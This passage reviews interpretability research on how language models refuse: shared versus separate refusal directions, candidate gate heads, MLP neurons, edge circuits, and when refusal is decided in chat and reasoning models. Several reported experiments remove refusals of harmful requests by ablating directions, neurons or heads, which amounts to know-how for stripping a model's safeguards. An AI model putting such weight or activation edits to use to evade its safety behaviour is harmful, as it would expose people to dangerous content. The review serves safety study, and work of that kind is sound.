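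The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Son and colleagues matched the topics so closely that a question about a fictional person's phone number may also look like a breach of privacy, which would make the two directions more alike. Itai and colleagues matched prompts within each kind of refusal but used different subjects for each kind. Their measure also counts a request for clarification as holding back, although a model that asks which film the user means has not necessarily refused.

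### Two components in Gemma-2-9B

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* provides the most direct argument for separate circuits. Its two categories are harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The researchers computed a direction for each by comparison with neutral questions. At layer 20 the two had a cosine of 0.25. They then switched off the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely associated with each category:

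| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| Questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

The fall to 35% makes the results look more like a clean double dissociation than they are, because it comes from a classifier that looks for refusal phrases. A judge model classified most of the lost refusals as deflections, in which Gemma changed the subject without giving the information. The share of replies that neither refused nor deflected rose only from zero to 10%. There is good evidence that one set of features selectively supports refusals of harmful requests, but the other set may mainly affect how Gemma declines to talk about itself.

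Another experiment shows more convincingly that the wording of a refusal can change separately from whether the model refuses. The researchers added the harmful-content direction while Gemma processed questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.16 such words per 100 tokens. When the researchers instead strengthened the harmful-content features on neutral questions, Gemma refused 8 of 50, and in one reply it warned that learning Spanish was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

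To test whether Gemma has two refusal circuits or two detectors that feed one mechanism, the researchers removed each set of features at layers 9 and 31 as well as layer 20, and measured how much more the model complied on a scale from 0 to 5. Removing the harmful-content features had almost no effect at layer 9 and a large effect at layer 20, while removing the other features had a small effect at all three layers. The researchers took this difference in how the effects varied across layers as evidence for two circuits.

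This inference is weak, since two detectors could also work at different depths. At layer 31, removing the harmful-content features raised compliance by 0.75 on harmful requests and by 0.65 on questions about the model. If separate inputs joined a shared stage, one would expect an effect that is specific at layer 20 to be almost equal at layer 31. The experiment was also small. The researchers fitted each direction to ten prompts per category, tested removal on at most 20, and sampled three of the model's 42 layers.

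### Overlap between circuits for different harms

Refusals of different harms could also depend on separate circuits. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, looked for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for each of five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content). They ranked the output channels of the MLP layers by their estimated influence on refusal and kept the top 20% for each category. The Jaccard index between pairs of these sets ranged from 0.54 to 0.61, averaging 0.571, so two sets share about 73% of their channels on average. Two random sets of this size would share about 20% and have an index of about 0.11.

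The overlap is substantial, but the method makes it more likely. To rank the channels, Kasliwal and colleagues compared how the model processed a harmful prompt followed by a stock refusal opening with how it processed the same prompt followed by a compliant one. They used the same lists of openings for every category. Channels that distinguish "I cannot" from "Sure" would therefore rank high in all five sets, even if the model used a separate circuit for each category to decide whether to refuse. They would have to repeat the ranking with harmless prompts to find out how much overlap the openings alone produce.

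Kasliwal and colleagues also edited the weights in each circuit to make the model refuse more, and tested the edited models on other categories. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit for crime raised refusals of sexual requests from 67.5% to 97.5%. In Gemma-3-4B, it raised refusals of legal requests from 30% to 95%, while the edit for legal requests raised them to 75%. Refusals in different categories probably share a step that comes after the model recognises the topic. However, every edit trained the model towards the same stock refusals, and each result comes from a single training run.

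### Many inputs and one control

Joad and colleagues reconcile these findings by proposing that refusal has a shared core, with other features that shape its style. On this account, separate signals for harm, lack of knowledge and other reasons feed into one shared control, and some of them also influence the wording. If so, strengthening any signal should cause refusals of every kind, disabling one signal should affect only its own kind of refusal, and disabling the shared control should affect them all.

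Most of the evidence agrees. Steering along nearly all of the 11 directions increased refusals on unrelated prompts, and removing the mixed direction ended 70 to 87% of refusals across categories. At layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B, removing the harmful-content features did not affect refusals of questions about the model. The harmful-content direction changed the vocabulary of a refusal but not whether the model refused, which is consistent with style being partly separate from the decision to refuse.

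Two results are hard to explain if refusals depend on a shared control. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found can end refusals without weakening the averaged direction, which is the best candidate for that control. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, steering along the ambiguity direction did not change how the model responded to harmful requests, although it should have if that direction were an input to a shared control. The ambiguity result is easier to accommodate, because asking for clarification may be a different behaviour from refusing. The independent directions are a more serious problem, since they affect refusals of the same kind of request. A shared control could still exist if it combines several signals and the averaged direction captures only one of them. Researchers could test this by finding a later signal that changes whenever they remove any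 of the independent directions, then restoring its normal value to see whether the refusals return.

On current evidence, refusals of different kinds of harmful request probably share one mechanism. Refusals due to lack of knowledge could plausibly share it too, but it is doubtful that refusals due to ambiguity do. These conclusions apply mainly to small chat models, since none of the models in these studies had more than 14 billion parameters. If larger models have room for more refusal directions, as the Qwen2.5 results suggest, their refusals may also depend on more separate signals.

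*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning, steering at the template tokens after the instruction reversed at most 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place. Suppressing the reasoning raised compliance to 70%. The written reasoning evidently supports refusal too, so a control that acts only at the template tokens cannot account for all refusals in these models.

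## Where in the network refusal is decided

If refusals of different kinds share one control, that control should have a location in the network. Orgad and colleagues narrowed refusal to a band of five to seven layers, but five layers of Llama-3.1 8B still contain 160 attention heads and 71,680 MLP neurons. Other researchers have searched individual heads, neurons and the connections between components, and have mostly found many parts that each contribute a little rather than one decisive part.

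### The search for a gate head

Frank made the most detailed search for a single attention head that triggers refusal. His main test case was political censorship, for which he used 120 pairs of questions. Each pair has one question about a subject that is sensitive in China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. He narrowed down Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads in three steps.

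First, he ranked the heads by their direct contribution to the scores of refusal words. The top-ranked heads are in the later layers.

Second, Frank altered heads by subtracting five times their component along a direction that marks sensitive content, and measured how much more likely the ordinary answer became. This reverses the component and leaves it four times its original size, so it is a stronger change than ablation, which would only remove the component. Head 7 of layer 22 had the largest effect.

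Third, Frank ran interchange tests on the ten heads that had ranked highest in the second step, looking for one with both necessity and sufficiency. He used a measure ℓ of how improbable the opening of the model's own answer to the control prompt is under the model, averaged over tokens. This value is higher after the sensitive prompt than after the control prompt. A head's necessity is the share of this difference that disappears when its activation on the sensitive prompt is replaced with its activation on the control prompt. Its sufficiency is the share that appears after the reverse swap.

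Head 17 of layer 17 had the best combined score, and Frank calls it the gate. Its necessity is 1.1%, so if ℓ were 2 after the control prompt and 3 after the sensitive one, swapping this head's activation would lower the 3 to 2.989. The effect is tiny but unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random sign flips of the data produced a combined score as high.

Which head matters most depends on which of the three methods is used. The gate head ranks between 277th and 314th by direct output and supplies less than 1% of the signal. The second method ranks a different head first. Only the interchange test ranks the gate head first, but Frank ran that test on ten heads, so one of the 1,142 he did not swap may have a larger effect.

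#### The amplifier heads

Frank then set the gate head's output to zero and measured the direct contributions of six heads in layers 22 and 23, which he calls amplifiers. Five weakened and one grew stronger. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate head weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, while removing random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9%. The most disruptive random head weakened them by 7.7%. The gate head therefore influences the later heads modestly more than other heads at similar depths do.

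In Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, removing the leading head also weakened most of the later heads that Frank tested. The exceptions included the head he describes as Phi's top amplifier, which grew stronger.

#### How much one head matters

Frank screened nine more models, for twelve in all, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The necessity of the leading head ranged from 1.0% in Mistral-7B to 8.4% in Gemma-2-2B. He tested four model families at two sizes each:

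| Models | Necessity of the leading head | Largest effect of altering one head (fall in ℓ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B → 9B | 8.4% → 1.9% | 1.015 → 0.129 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B → 14B | 3.4% → 2.6% | 1.422 → 0.083 |
| Qwen3, 8B → 32B | 1.1% → 3.2% | 0.137 → 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 72B | 2.4% → 1.3% | 0.906 → 0.016 |

An earlier abstract by Frank reports the same circuit design in all twelve models. It also reports that altering a single head has an effect up to 58 times weaker in the larger model, though the effect hardly changes in Qwen3. In the October 2026 version, Frank describes the heads in the nine additional models only as candidates. In Llama-3.3 70B, for example, two screening methods identified different heads, 51 layers apart.

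Changes in internal scores don't always change the reply, so Frank also had people read Phi-4-mini's replies to harmful requests after he had intervened on different groups of heads:

| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13, the gate head's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

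Altering the gate head alone made almost no difference, but altering ten heads in different layers ended most refusals. Altering the group of 26 heads ended fewer refusals than altering the group of ten, possibly because the larger group includes heads that work against refusal. No condition altered ten random heads to show how much of the effect comes from general disruption. In Gemma-2-2B, altering all the selected heads together lowered refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

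The political test makes the gate head's role in refusal less certain because Qwen3-8B refuses few of the sensitive questions. An automatic count found nine refusals among 120, eight of them about Tiananmen Square, and two human readers of a separate run counted 22 and 44. The model usually gives an evasive, politically slanted, or factual answer instead.

The measure ℓ also mixes refusal with subject matter. The opening of an answer about the Berlin Wall is improbable after a question about Tiananmen Square, even for a model that would answer both questions. A head that only moves information about the question's subject to the end of the prompt could therefore score well.

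MLP layers may matter more than the gate head. When Frank swapped the outputs of whole MLP layers in Qwen3-8B, the strongest ones changed an internal signal for sensitive content by 5.2 to 8.7 units, compared with about 2 for the gate head. The comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is much larger than a head, but it means that attention heads are at most part of the mechanism. Frank now calls the gate head an upstream trigger rather than a self-contained refusal mechanism. The gate head's effect also shrinks when a request is encoded.

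### Many heads with small shares

Other studies of attention heads also find that no single head carries refusal. Reblitz-Richardson measured which components write the refusal signal in OLMo-3 at the token just before the reply. The leading head, in layer 16, accounts for 11.7% of what the heads specifically contribute. The top ten account for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP layers supply 38% of everything written at that token. None of the ten leading heads mainly copies information about harm or morality, so each probably passes on a mixture.

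Son and colleagues found a similar pattern for the direction that safety refusals share with refusals for lack of knowledge. In all three models, removing the five heads most closely aligned with this direction reduced the signal along it more than removing random heads did. Copying those heads' outputs into runs on answerable prompts raised the signal. They note that these results don't establish a complete circuit.

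*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measured how interventions inside a Llama model changed its decisions to refuse. Copying one head's output at the final token from an answered prompt into a refused one reversed at most 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. For harmful requests, it reversed none of ten refusals with any of the 15 heads tested. Steering at layer 30 alone cut the refusal rate on harmless requests from 55% to about 18%. Changing the whole residual stream at one layer can therefore reduce refusals even when changing any single head in that region has little or no effect.

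In early experiments on Llama-2 7B, researchers found that six attention heads were enough to cause refusal. When they copied these heads' outputs from harmful prompts into harmless ones and doubled their strength, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. But suppressing the same heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so it must have had other routes to refusal.

### Neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts

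MLP layers supply much of the refusal signal, so it makes sense to examine their neurons individually. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They subtracted each neuron's average activation on the harmless prompts from its average on the harmful ones, and discarded neurons that respond strongly to almost any prompt. They then selected the 0.1% with the largest differences (about 460 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B) and set their activations to zero while the models replied to 100 harmful requests.

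| Chat model | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 8% |

Refusals fell by more than half in six of the eight models. The models stayed fluent, and average accuracy on MMLU changed by less than one point. Unlike Frank's single-head effects, these effects are still large in models with 70 billion parameters or more, perhaps because the number of neurons removed grows with model size.

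These percentages come from a search for refusal phrases, which can overstate how much a model complies. A judge model scored the same kind of replies for harmful compliance, and after the removal the scores rose by only 6% on average in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. Many of the Llama replies probably contained no refusal phrase but still gave the user little of what he asked for. Herring and colleagues don't report removing an equal number of random neurons for comparison.

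Removing a different set of neurons, chosen using just eight pairs of prompts, also reduced refusals. Llama-3.1 8B's refusals fell from 89% to 5%, a larger drop than with the set chosen from 100 pairs.

#### The same neurons in base models

Herring and colleagues repeated the search in the base version of each model. They found neurons with comparable differences in activation, but changing them altered only the content of the output. When asked how to pick a lock, the base version of Llama-3.2 1B normally repeats the question. With the selected neurons off, it produced a statement that lock picking is a skill one can learn. With the neurons at double strength, it began to describe how to pick a padlock. In the chat version, doubling the strength of the selected neurons produced a firmer refusal.

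Amplification gives a better comparison than removal because most base models rarely refuse, which leaves little for removal to reduce. Qwen2.5 72B, the one base model that often refused, refused less after removal (21%, down from 35%), which doesn't fit the claim that only content changes in base models. Still, no amount of amplification made a base model refuse. *Model Neuroscience*, Nous Research's own account of the work, describes fine-tuning as connecting an existing structure in the base model to a behavioural gate.

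The word "connecting" may suggest more continuity between the base and chat models than the data support. The layers involved stay the same, but only 17 of the top 200 neurons for refusal in the Llama-3.2 1B chat model were also among the top 200 in its base model. In Qwen2.5 3B, 28 were.

The location of the top neurons is also weak evidence about refusal. In the chat version of Llama-3.2 1B, 87% of the top neurons for refusal are in the last three layers. But when Herring and colleagues used the same method on other tasks, those layers held 86.5% of the top neurons for naming capital cities and 82.5% of those for subject-verb agreement. The method ranks neurons by raw differences in activation, and it finds neurons in late layers whatever the task.

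Kasliwal and colleagues ranked components differently and found refusal in other places. They estimated the influence of MLP output channels on refusal in Llama-3.1 8B. The selected channels were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in between. Since their method favours channels that distinguish refusal openings from compliant ones, the channels in the final layer may only help produce the opening words.

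### Connections that rebuild the signal

In a finer search, researchers treat each pair of an earlier and a later component as a connection, or edge, and change what passes along it without changing anything else. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, did this in Qwen2.5-7B. They divided the model at layer 15, where they measured the refusal direction, and looked for the edges before that layer that produce the refusal signal.

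They compared a clean run on a harmful prompt with a corrupted run on the same prompt, in which they removed the refusal direction everywhere. For a set of edges *C* and a measure *m*, here the refusal signal at layer 15, they computed

$$F = \frac{m(C\ \text{only}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}, \qquad N = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(C\ \text{removed})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

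"*C* only" means that the edges in *C* carry their clean values and all others carry corrupted ones. "*C* removed" means the reverse. A connected set of 699 of the 260,956 edges (0.27%) gave *F* = 98.8% and *N* = 93.9%. These edges alone restore nearly all of the signal, and it nearly disappears when they are corrupted.

To test the effect on refusal itself, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a different set of edges, the 3,000 with the highest individual scores. The model normally refused 94% of harmful requests. It refused 95% when all the other edges lost their clean values, and 20% when only these 3,000 did.

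They then asked whether the lost refusals depend on the refusal direction or on something else the edges carry. Removing the 3,000 edges lowered the log-odds of a refusal opening from 4.94 to −9.73, while removing random sets left it between 4.55 and 4.70. They next restored a single number at each token of the prompt, the activation's position along the refusal direction at layer 15. The log-odds rose to 4.10, which recovers

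$$\frac{4.10 - (-9.73)}{4.94 - (-9.73)} \approx 94\%$$

of the loss. Nearly everything that these edges do for refusal therefore passes through one coordinate. This is strong support for a narrow control point in this model, though the measure is the score of a refusal opening rather than a complete reply.

#### Rebuilding a signal and forming it

The 699 edges do not show how the model gets from a harmful request to a refusal signal. Suppose that component A detects a weapon and records this along one direction, and component B turns that record into a signal along the refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction deletes B's signal but not A's record, which lies along a different direction. A's output is then the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so the search assigns A no importance, and leaving A out of the circuit does not reduce the circuit's performance.

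The other 260,257 edges therefore still carry almost everything the model has computed about the request, and the selected edges only have to restore one missing component. To find out how the signal first forms, researchers would have to compare a harmful prompt with a harmless one, so that the recognition of harm also differs between the runs.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu made such a comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but not for refusal. When they altered only the sycophancy signal in the prompt, a connected set of 16,451 edges could rebuild it. When they changed the instructions instead, even 200,000 edges fell slightly short of the 85% they required for a faithful circuit. The refusal signal could also involve far more than 699 edges when it forms naturally.

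Their search after layer 15 also supports the idea of a narrow control point. They joined the 699 edges to 10,000 later ones and compared this two-part circuit with a circuit of the same size found by searching the whole model at once. The model refused 91% of harmful requests with only the two-part circuit intact, and 52% with only the other circuit intact. Dividing the network at the refusal signal evidently gives a more compact description of it. But the two-part circuit passes on the whole activation at layer 15, so this result alone doesn't show that the one coordinate is enough.

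### A search that found no crisp circuit

In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Daniel Tan looked directly for the circuit that forms the refusal signal in an 18-layer model from Google's first Gemma series, and concluded that there may be no such circuit. He did the project alone as part of an application to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The report is undated but cites papers from June 2024.

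Tan wrote three pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as a request for a manual on assembling a bomb and one on assembling a table. The study of edges lacks this kind of comparison. He copied the residual stream from one prompt's run into the other's to locate the relevant information. Up to about layer 6, only the changed word matters. Between layers 6 and 12, the information moves to the last token, and after layer 12 only the last token matters.

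But when Tan swapped the outputs of individual attention or MLP blocks, refusal hardly changed. Several MLP layers between 6 and 12 each contributed a large part of the signal, while some attention layers added to it and others reduced it. The later layers, which turn the signal into words, looked even messier. He calls the work a largely negative result and says of a crisp circuit that he is "sceptical that one exists".

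He found eight heads through which the last token attends strongly to the changed word. Replacing their activations with those from the harmless version of the request reversed 90% of the change in his refusal measure, and the model answered all three harmful requests. But the same intervention did not reduce refusals on a larger and more varied set of prompts. The eight heads probably affect refusal only when the harmful word comes right at the end of the request, as it does in all his pairs.

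Failing to find a circuit in one small model with three pairs of prompts is weak evidence that none exists. But Frank and Reblitz-Richardson later used far more prompts and better controls, and they also found that refusal was divided among many components. Tan's failure with the eight heads also suggests that any small circuit in this literature may explain little beyond one prompt format.

#### Backup components

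Tan offers self-repair as another reason why removing single blocks has so little effect. When one component fails, later ones may compensate. His evidence is that the refusal signal returns after he deletes it, most fully when he deletes it early, for instance at layer 5. But the signal normally builds up between layers 3 and 12, so the layers after 5 would add most of it anyway. Self-repair would require them to add more than usual.

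In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1 8B for small sets of sparse-autoencoder features whose removal makes the model answer a harmful request. Some features that support refusal stayed inactive until the researchers suppressed earlier ones. Because of such backups, Frank's small necessity scores may understate what the gate head does.

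#### Different detectors for different requests

The inputs to the refusal signal also vary between requests. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses gradients to find which features at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B would most increase activation along the refusal direction at layer 15. The researchers chose three harmless prompts that the model answers but comes close to refusing.

| Request | Features that would raise refusal most |
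|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| A laboratory experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, concealment |

Adding these features generally made the model refuse, and the refusal matched the feature. With the scam feature added, the model refused to help anyone defraud a client. Features for greetings and farewells worked against refusal of the hugging request. The features that mattered differed for each prompt, so circuits traced on different topics could look quite different even if they end in the same signal. Three handmade prompts are too few to show how general this is, but the result fits the proposal by Joad and colleagues that many inputs feed one control.

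### One lever, many contributors

A localised lever and a distributed computation can both be real, because the residual stream is a sum. If **c**₁, **c**₂ and so on are the outputs of all the components so far, including the token's initial vector, the refusal signal is

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x} = \sum_j \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{c}_j$$

Tan found that this signal is about 4 on harmless prompts and 11 on harmful ones in Gemma 2B, and that clear refusals begin at about 6. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 components each add 0.07 on a harmful prompt, making up the difference of 7. Removing one component leaves the signal at 10.93, and the model still refuses. A researcher would have to remove 72 to bring the signal below 6. Removing the direction sets the signal to zero in one step.

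Real components contribute unequally, so a smaller group can be enough, as the ten heads were in Phi-4-mini. But the example shows why experiments on single heads produce effects of a few per cent while experiments on the direction nearly abolish refusal, without the results contradicting each other.

Refusal can therefore be localised well to particular layers and to a direction, but poorly to individual attention heads. It could still be a gate, since the substantia nigra also acts as a gate through a population of neurons. But the poor localisation to heads is evidence against the idea that an auditor could read the decision from one head or a few neurons.

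It is less clear whether the model decides to refuse at the point where refusal can be controlled. Tan held the refusal signal at a series of values from 0 to 12 and found that the score of "I", the word that opens Gemma's refusals, rose smoothly and almost linearly relative to the average of all other words. He saw no jump, as an abruptly closing gate would produce. This suggests a competition, in which the reply would change when "I" scored higher than the word that opens an answer. But if a gate suppressed only the few words that can begin an answer, the average over the whole vocabulary would barely change.

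## When the decision is made

The remaining test is whether the model decides to refuse before it writes its reply. The first words of a reply usually show whether the model will refuse, which suggests that it does decide beforehand. But it could also make the choice again at every token.

### The first few tokens

The best-known evidence for an early decision comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions on 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer. At each position *k* in the answer, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far training had moved the model's next-token probabilities:

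$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* with the subscript *<k* is the answer so far, and *v* runs over the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the base model gives one of them a probability of 0.1 and the chat model gives it 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If they give it 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, the divergence is 0.02. In both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so training had mainly changed how replies begin.

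Training may only need to change the opening of a reply, because a base model will usually continue a refusal that has already begun. When Qi and colleagues made base Llama-2 start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also point out that training does little to teach a model more than the opening. People who write sample conversations don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

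Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. If a model gives the desired token a probability *p*, the gradient of log *p* with respect to that token's score is 1 − *p*. The gradient is therefore 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.05 for one with a probability of 0.95. Base models predict the later words of a refusal more confidently than the first ones, so they learn less from the later words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation. The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes near certainty about later words, but the probabilities they measured level off at around 0.5, where the gradient is smaller but still about 0.5.

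In later work, the finding still holds for standard training, but refusal need not be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference optimisation with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to write an assessment before it commits to a decision. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. How deep the effect goes therefore depends on the training, and may be weak evidence about refusal itself.

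These measurements show where training changed the probabilities, but not when the model decides whether to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence. Models that refuse nearly every harmful request at the start of a reply rarely begin to refuse once a harmful answer is under way. But when the researchers inserted the template tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of such an answer, most of the well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time. A linear probe at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, outperforming a probe at the last word of the answer.

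The model can evidently still recognise harm deep into a reply, but it doesn't use this to refuse while writing normally. We would expect this if the gate operated only at the template tokens. However, the inserted tokens also mark the start of a new turn, so the model may be making a new decision about a longer conversation instead of reconsidering its earlier one.

### One push or many in Sarvam-30B

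Kompella and Mahajan present the strongest case against a single early decision. They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model. In every layer but the first, 128 small networks called experts replace the MLP, and the model uses six of them for each token. The harm directions of the Indian languages are close to the English one and even closer to each other, with an average cosine of 0.95 at layer 11, so the model represents harm in almost the same way in all six languages.

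To follow what happens to a single push at layer 10, they estimated the log probability of refusal words at that layer and later ones:

| Layer | Without the addition | With the addition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (last) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

Kompella and Mahajan say the effect fades within about two layers. Their figures show a slower decline, with nearly all of the effect left at layer 12 and about a third at layer 14, but none of it reaches the output.

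Repeating the push at every generated token brought back refusals in 65% of the harmful cases but made the model refuse only 4% of the harmless requests. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. In a separate comparison, adding the harm direction at later layers recovered fewer refusals, falling from 93% at layer 8 to 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14.

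If the model decided whether to refuse only once, at the end of the prompt, a strong enough intervention before that point should be sufficient to change the decision. In Sarvam-30B, the intervention had to continue while the model generated its response. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model decides over the course of generation.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the two experiments measured different things. The first measured how likely a refusal word was to be the next token, while the second counted refusals in the text the model went on to write. A log probability of −38 means a refusal word had practically no chance of coming next, with or without the push, probably because Sarvam-30B writes its reasoning first. The push could have changed whether the model eventually refused without making a refusal word more likely at that point. A fair comparison would apply the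 push once, let the model finish and count the refusals.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, ran a similar experiment on two other reasoning models, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on the output of its large model R1. Adding a refusal direction just once, at the first generated token, reduced the share of harmful replies from 37% to 7% in the Llama-based model and from 49% to 15% in the Qwen-based one.

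The first push may also have faded for a more general reason. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) argue in *CircuitSteer* that later layers tend to compensate for a change made at a single layer. To prevent this, they steer at several layers. The fading may therefore reflect how networks respond to steering more than how they refuse.

#### The component that opposes refusal

Sarvam-30B's last layer can also change whether the model refuses while it is writing. To estimate how much each component affects the score of refusal words, Kompella and Mahajan multiplied the component's activation by the gradient of that score. The experts in the last layer contributed +9.5 and the attention heads −8.9, while all other layers contributed close to zero. Because the two contributions nearly cancel, slightly weakening the attention heads can shift the model towards refusal.

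Halving the experts' output restored about half of the missing refusals and did little damage. The model refused one of 35 harmless requests, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose by 9%. Doubling the experts' output more than doubled perplexity and degraded the text. Edits to individual heads appeared to have no effect, but most of those runs ended before the model had committed to an answer.

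Kompella and Mahajan found a similar pair of components in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they tested without written reasoning. The components contribute +10.2 at layer 47 and −10.2 at layer 40. Opposition to refusal is therefore not limited to reasoning models or to Sarvam. Kompella and Mahajan did not test in Qwen whether a push has to continue through generation, so the evidence that it does comes from only one model.

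### What the last prompt token settles

In ordinary chat models, the information that refusal depends on has reached the last prompt token by the middle layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* includes a classifier that predicts from this token's activation whether the model's most probable reply is a refusal. When the classifier is confident, its prediction is good enough to replace checking the reply's opening words.

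The same study shows that the prompt does not completely determine whether a model refuses. When the researchers made the choice of each token much more random than usual, seven models kept an average of 91.9% of their refusals. The activation at the last prompt token is identical every time a model samples a reply to the same prompt, so it can fix only the probability of a refusal, and the random choice of the first few words determines the outcome.

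Reasoning models also carry an early signal of whether they will refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained linear probes on four such models, including GPT-OSS-20B. The probes used the activation at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. Probes at positions along the prompt were weak until near its end, where their accuracy rose sharply.

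Written reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain why Sarvam-30B looks different, but language might. Kompella and Mahajan applied the repeated push only to Indian-language requests that the model had answered, so the usual route to refusal had already failed in these cases. That route may also differ between languages in the late layers. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English are also in the top ten for each Indian language, compared with at most two at the last layer.

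The choice of measure probably explains more. Ri and colleagues asked whether the outcome is predictable, while Kompella and Mahajan asked whether it can still change. An outcome can be predictable and still be open to change. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, a probe at the end of the prompt will look very accurate, even if later computation could still reverse every one of those refusals.

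### How refusal forms in a reasoning trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, affects refusal. For each of 1,946 prompts, they had four models write five traces and then five answers from each trace. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, answers from the same trace agreed more closely than answers from different traces, which would not happen if the prompt alone determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, scores for answers from the same trace had an average standard deviation of only 0.003, partly because the model refuses most of the prompts.

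The researchers then took prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the trace and had the model rewrite the trace from successive points. In DeepSeek's Llama-based model, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and openings with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate another's traces may learn to write what looks like deliberation without it functioning as deliberation, but the two models also differ in size and other respects.

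Ri and colleagues found more generally that models commit early to refusing or complying. They cut reasoning traces short at various points, sampled eight answers from each shortened trace and computed the variance 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. This equals 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0.19 when 95% are. With only the first fifth of the trace, the average variance was already below 0.2 in every model. For 70 to 97% of prompts, the majority outcome was the same with reasoning as without it.

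Much of the deliberation in the text also had no measurable effect. Between 15 and 34% of the traces swung from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers before and after each swing, and found no significant change in the refusal rate for 71 to 92% of the swings. The remaining swings usually changed the rate in the direction the text implied.

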